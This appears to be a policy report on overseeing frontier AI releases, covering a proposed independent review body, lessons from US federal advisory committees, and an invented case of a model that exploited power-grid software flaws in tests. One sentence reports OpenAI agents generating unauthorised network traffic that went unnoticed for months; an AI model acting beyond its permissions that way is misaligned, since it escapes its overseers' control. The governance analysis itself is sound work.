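*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes a term sheet for a body of five to seven people that would judge companies' statements and leave the testing of models to others. Labs, and organisations that fund or use their models, would publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can stop a training run or a release, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI systems help build new ones faster than anyone can check them.

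The body would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number and a power to stop, which someone must have used or tested. A company that had never done either could say so. The number might be how many decisions the company changed after an objection, which is harder to fake than a general promise to listen.

In the term sheet, the body's independence depends on who can remove a member and who pays. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This rule would prevent a minister from dismissing everyone at once, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. Participating labs and large investors would pay into a common fund, and none could provide more than 20% of the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, the failed energy company, whose auditor approved its accounts while earning millions from it. The cap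 means the fund needs at least five contributors, and with so few frontier labs, some would probably have to be investors.

The body would show each organisation its judgment before publication and print the organisation's unedited reply beside it. It would publish its first judgments within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, which is too slow for a release in 30 days, though the body could issue emergency statements after an incident.

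Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their proposal. A voluntary agreement does not bind a lab that refuses to sign, so they expect that governments will eventually need to legislate. The term sheet covers how members leave but not who appoints the first ones, so a founder who picked all seven could shape the body's judgments for years without funding it. The body could confirm that a company had named someone with the power to stop a release, but it could not advise that person whether to use that power. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

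### Lessons from criminal justice and federal committees

*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford Law School student project, compared existing institutions that might serve as models for overseeing AI in policing and the courts. The six criteria were ease of creation, expertise, openness, stability, influence on policy, and ability to respond to new developments. No model did well on all six, and the bodies that were easiest to create also tended to be the easiest to close.

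The National Commission on Forensic Science is their clearest example. From 2013 to 2017 it advised the US Justice Department on methods such as fingerprint analysis. Subcommittees did sustained technical work between its public meetings. The department adopted many of its recommendations and told its laboratories to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in reports and testimony. Former participants told the researchers that it had helped to have subcommittees and access to the department's leaders, who did not vet the advice beforehand. The commission closed when its charter expired after a change of president.

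A board has advised the FBI on shared police databases since 1994, and it reported that the bureau adopted 96% of its recommendations in the 2025 fiscal year. Police forces that ignore the resulting standards can lose access to the databases. Astrachan and colleagues suggest giving an AI committee similar influence by making federal grants, or access to shared testing tools, depend on following its standards. The 96% is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the board reported the figure itself and nearly all its members work in law enforcement, so they may mostly recommend what the FBI already wants. That year, 38% of all federal committees reported contributing to major policy changes.

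The Stanford team recommends "two-tier" expertise, meaning a representative group of decision-makers with a permanent technical staff. This differs from a private subcommittee under a public parent committee. The team also recommends requiring officials to respond to advice and giving the body a fast procedure for new dangers and a slower one for monitoring. It sets no time limit for the fast procedure.

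The team wrongly says that Congress must renew each committee's charter every two years. That decision, which affects stability, normally belongs to the President or the agency that receives the advice.

The six criteria also don't include access to a company's data. The Stanford report describes how Dan Clark, a prosecutor in Seattle, asked the company Axon how often its tool for drafting police reports made things up, and Axon refused to tell him. A well-designed committee could also be refused such data.

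The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on making federal committees easier to run. It wants a simpler disclosure form, and it wants agencies to publish the circumstances in which they let members with conflicts of interest take part. It also suggests that health agencies check members' declarations against Open Payments, a federal database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and hospitals. Open Payments does not cover AI companies, so an agency checking an AI specialist would depend much more on the specialist's own declarations.

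The federation would also let agencies create committees without consulting the General Services Administration. That agency's December 2025 rewrite of the rules, which it said would "increase accountability", instead extended the consultation requirement to some subcommittees. Dropping the requirement would save time and paperwork but make it easier for an agency to create a committee just to endorse a decision it had already made.

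### A model due for release in 30 days

In this invented case, a federal agency learns on day 0 that a company will release a new model on day 30. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited flaws in software that runs power grids. The agency cannot block the release but can ask the company to delay it or restrict who may use the model. The agency wants advice on whether the danger is real.

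Suppose the company hands over its test logs on day 2. Specialists need six days to study them, a group needs four more to agree on a text, and a parent committee needs three to read it before meeting. These times are guesses, and six days may be too few for the specialists. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

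The waiting periods in the table come from the General Services Administration's current regulation and count calendar days.

| Route | Minimum wait under the rules | Estimated working time | Advice ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advisory committee with a subcommittee | 14 days, or 7 if the two notice periods overlap | 30 days to recruit, 6 to study the logs, 4 to draft, 3 for the full committee to read | Day 43 |
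| Standing committee with a standing technical subcommittee | 7 days | 2 days waiting for the logs, 6 to study them, 4 to draft, 3 for the full committee to read | Day 15 |
| Separate advice from individual experts | None | 2 days waiting for the logs, 6 to study them, 2 for staff to compare the answers | Day 10 |
| All-federal group | None | 2 days waiting for the logs, 6 to study them, 4 to draft | Day 12 |

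The waiting periods add nothing to these totals, because the agency can recruit members or study the logs while they run.

#### A new advisory committee

The 14 days in the table combine the notice periods for the committee's charter and its first meeting. The regulation does not expressly forbid publishing both notices on the same day, but a cautious agency would file the charter first. If the President ordered the committee's creation, the agency could skip the first notice and the consultation.

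Neither shortcut would produce advice by the day of release, because the agency would still have to recruit the members. To meet that date, it would have to recruit everyone in 17 days. The timetable allows 30, which is already only a third of the time it took to recruit the particle physics panel.

The public would learn about the problem early, perhaps too early, because the notice announcing the committee must include the agency's written explanation of why it needs one. If the explanation took ten days to prepare and clear, anyone, including hackers, could read about the agency's concern on day 10, before any adviser had seen the logs. The company would then have to show those logs to people it might never have dealt with. The agency could appoint one of the lab's employees as a representative member with a vote, but it would do better to question her as a witness.

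#### A standing committee with a standing subcommittee

The subcommittee can start reading the logs in private on day 2. The agency must announce the parent committee's meeting by day 8 to hold it on day 15. The notice must summarise the agenda and give the legal grounds for closing any part of the meeting. The parent committee can then discuss the confidential evidence in a closed session and debate the rest in public. Members who work for competing labs should leave the closed session.

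The public would see the redacted draft and hear the open debate 15 days before the release. The minutes would be less useful. With a 90-day limit for certifying them, they might not appear until day 105, 75 days after the release. An employee of the lab could explain the tests to the subcommittee and correct factual errors in its draft, but would have no part in its conclusions or the vote.

This route also leaves some room for delay. The specialists could take 21 days to study the logs, instead of six, and the committee would still finish on the day of release, although the agency would then have no time to negotiate with the company.

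#### Separate advice from individual experts

The agency could send the logs to five experts who had signed confidentiality agreements and have all their opinions by day 8. But the experts would not have tested one another's reasoning. If three thought the danger was real and two blamed a faulty test, the agency's staff would have to decide who was right, even though the agency had asked for help because it could not judge the evidence itself.

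A lab employee could be one of the five, on the same terms as the others, so the agency should record each expert's employer beside her opinion. The advisory committee rules would not require the agency to tell the public anything, so outsiders might learn about the advice only if the agency published it or someone obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

#### An all-federal group

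Government specialists could read the logs, repeat some of the tests and, if they had clearance, compare the results with classified intelligence. The company might cooperate more readily because no competitor would be present. One precedent is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists first members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's job included jointly assessing security risks and trying to break models' safeguards.

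An agency copying this membership would need to be careful with the exemption, because contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and their scientists may not count as federal employees. Lab employees could not join the group, though they could answer its questions.

The public might learn nothing before the release. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government's main centre for testing models has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. CNA reported that the public learned what the Super Intelligence Force discussed on 12 November from a spokesperson's statement. People might learn from such a statement that officials had judged a model safe, but they could not use it to check why.

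The agency could combine routes by asking federal testers to repeat the company's tests from day 2 and give the results to the standing subcommittee, which would then depend less on the company's account.

### Six choices for an urgent question

In the example, having members already in place saves more time than any other change. The agency should finish their conflict-of-interest checks, confidentiality agreements and any security clearances before a question arrives. It should also get any subcommittee with outside specialists approved in advance, because the required consultation has no deadline. However, a standing group can become out of date and too comfortable with the agency that chose it. Fixed terms would help. So would a longer list of cleared specialists from which the committee's chair could pick for each question, though the agency would be paying to vet people it might never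 call on.

The official should put the question in writing and publish as much of it as security allows. It should be specific enough for the committee to answer in two weeks, such as whether someone with ordinary computing skills could use the model to disrupt a power grid, given the safeguards the company plans, and which restrictions would prevent it. "Is this model safe?" is too vague. The committee should also be free to add a question of its own, because whoever writes the question can keep an awkward subject out of the answer. If the official asks only about power grids, the committee may not mention that the model is even more useful for attacking hospitals.

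A fixed deadline forces the advisers to deliver while their advice still matters, but the company can exploit it. If the time runs from the official's question, the company can use up most of it by sending the logs late. If it runs from the arrival of the logs, the company decides when it starts. The agency could set separate deadlines for the evidence and the advice, and the committee could report publicly if the evidence did not come. A more serious worry is that the advisers would meet the deadline by doing less. They could at least attach a list of the tests they had no time to examine, so that officials would know how far to rely on the advice.

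When the evidence will take longer to study than the deadline allows, the committee could give interim advice and review it later in public. To preserve the subcommittee's legal exemption, the parent committee would have to adopt this advice itself, in a meeting called at short notice and partly closed if necessary. The advice should briefly state the recommendation, how confident members are, what evidence is missing, and the date it lapses.

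Suppose the specialists in the power-grid case need 30 days with the logs. The parent committee could meet on day 10 and advise the company to temporarily limit access to the model to approved security teams. The subcommittee would finish its study on day 32 and its draft on day 36. The parent committee would hold a full public meeting on day 45, hear from the company and outside critics, and confirm, change or withdraw the advice. If it did none of these by day 60, the interim advice would lapse.

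The review may come too late to undo a mistake. If the committee wrongly advises on day 10 that the model is safe, and the company lets anyone download it, nobody can recall the copies. Members who have already voted may also want to defend their first answer. So interim advice is better suited to reversible steps, such as a short delay or restricted access, than to declaring a model safe. Even a short delay could let a competitor take the lead, though. An expiry date on the advice limits the damage from a false alarm but does not compensate the company.

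Publishing the subcommittee's draft beside the adopted text would show what the parent committee had changed. It would add little work, because the draft, apart from any trade secrets, is already a public record by then. But critics and investors might quote the draft's wording, such as "unsuitable for release", even if the committee had good reason to change it to "suitable with restrictions". A sentence explaining each important change would make that harder. A subcommittee that fears the comparison may write a blander draft, so the agency should also record any disagreements among members.

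Finally, officials should have to publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. For committees that advise the President, the regulation allows up to a year to report to Congress on what became of their recommendations. In the power-grid case, that report could arrive more than 11 months after the release. A reply due before day 30 would be much more useful, though officials would hold back any confidential reasons until the company had fixed the flaw.

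The duty to reply could, however, discourage officials from asking a committee. An official who expects unwelcome advice could lawfully consult five experts separately, or ask an all-federal group, and owe the public no explanation. Congress could reduce that incentive by requiring a public reply to any outside or internal advice on whether a frontier model is safe to release, however the agency obtained it. Officials could still avoid the duty by not asking anyone.
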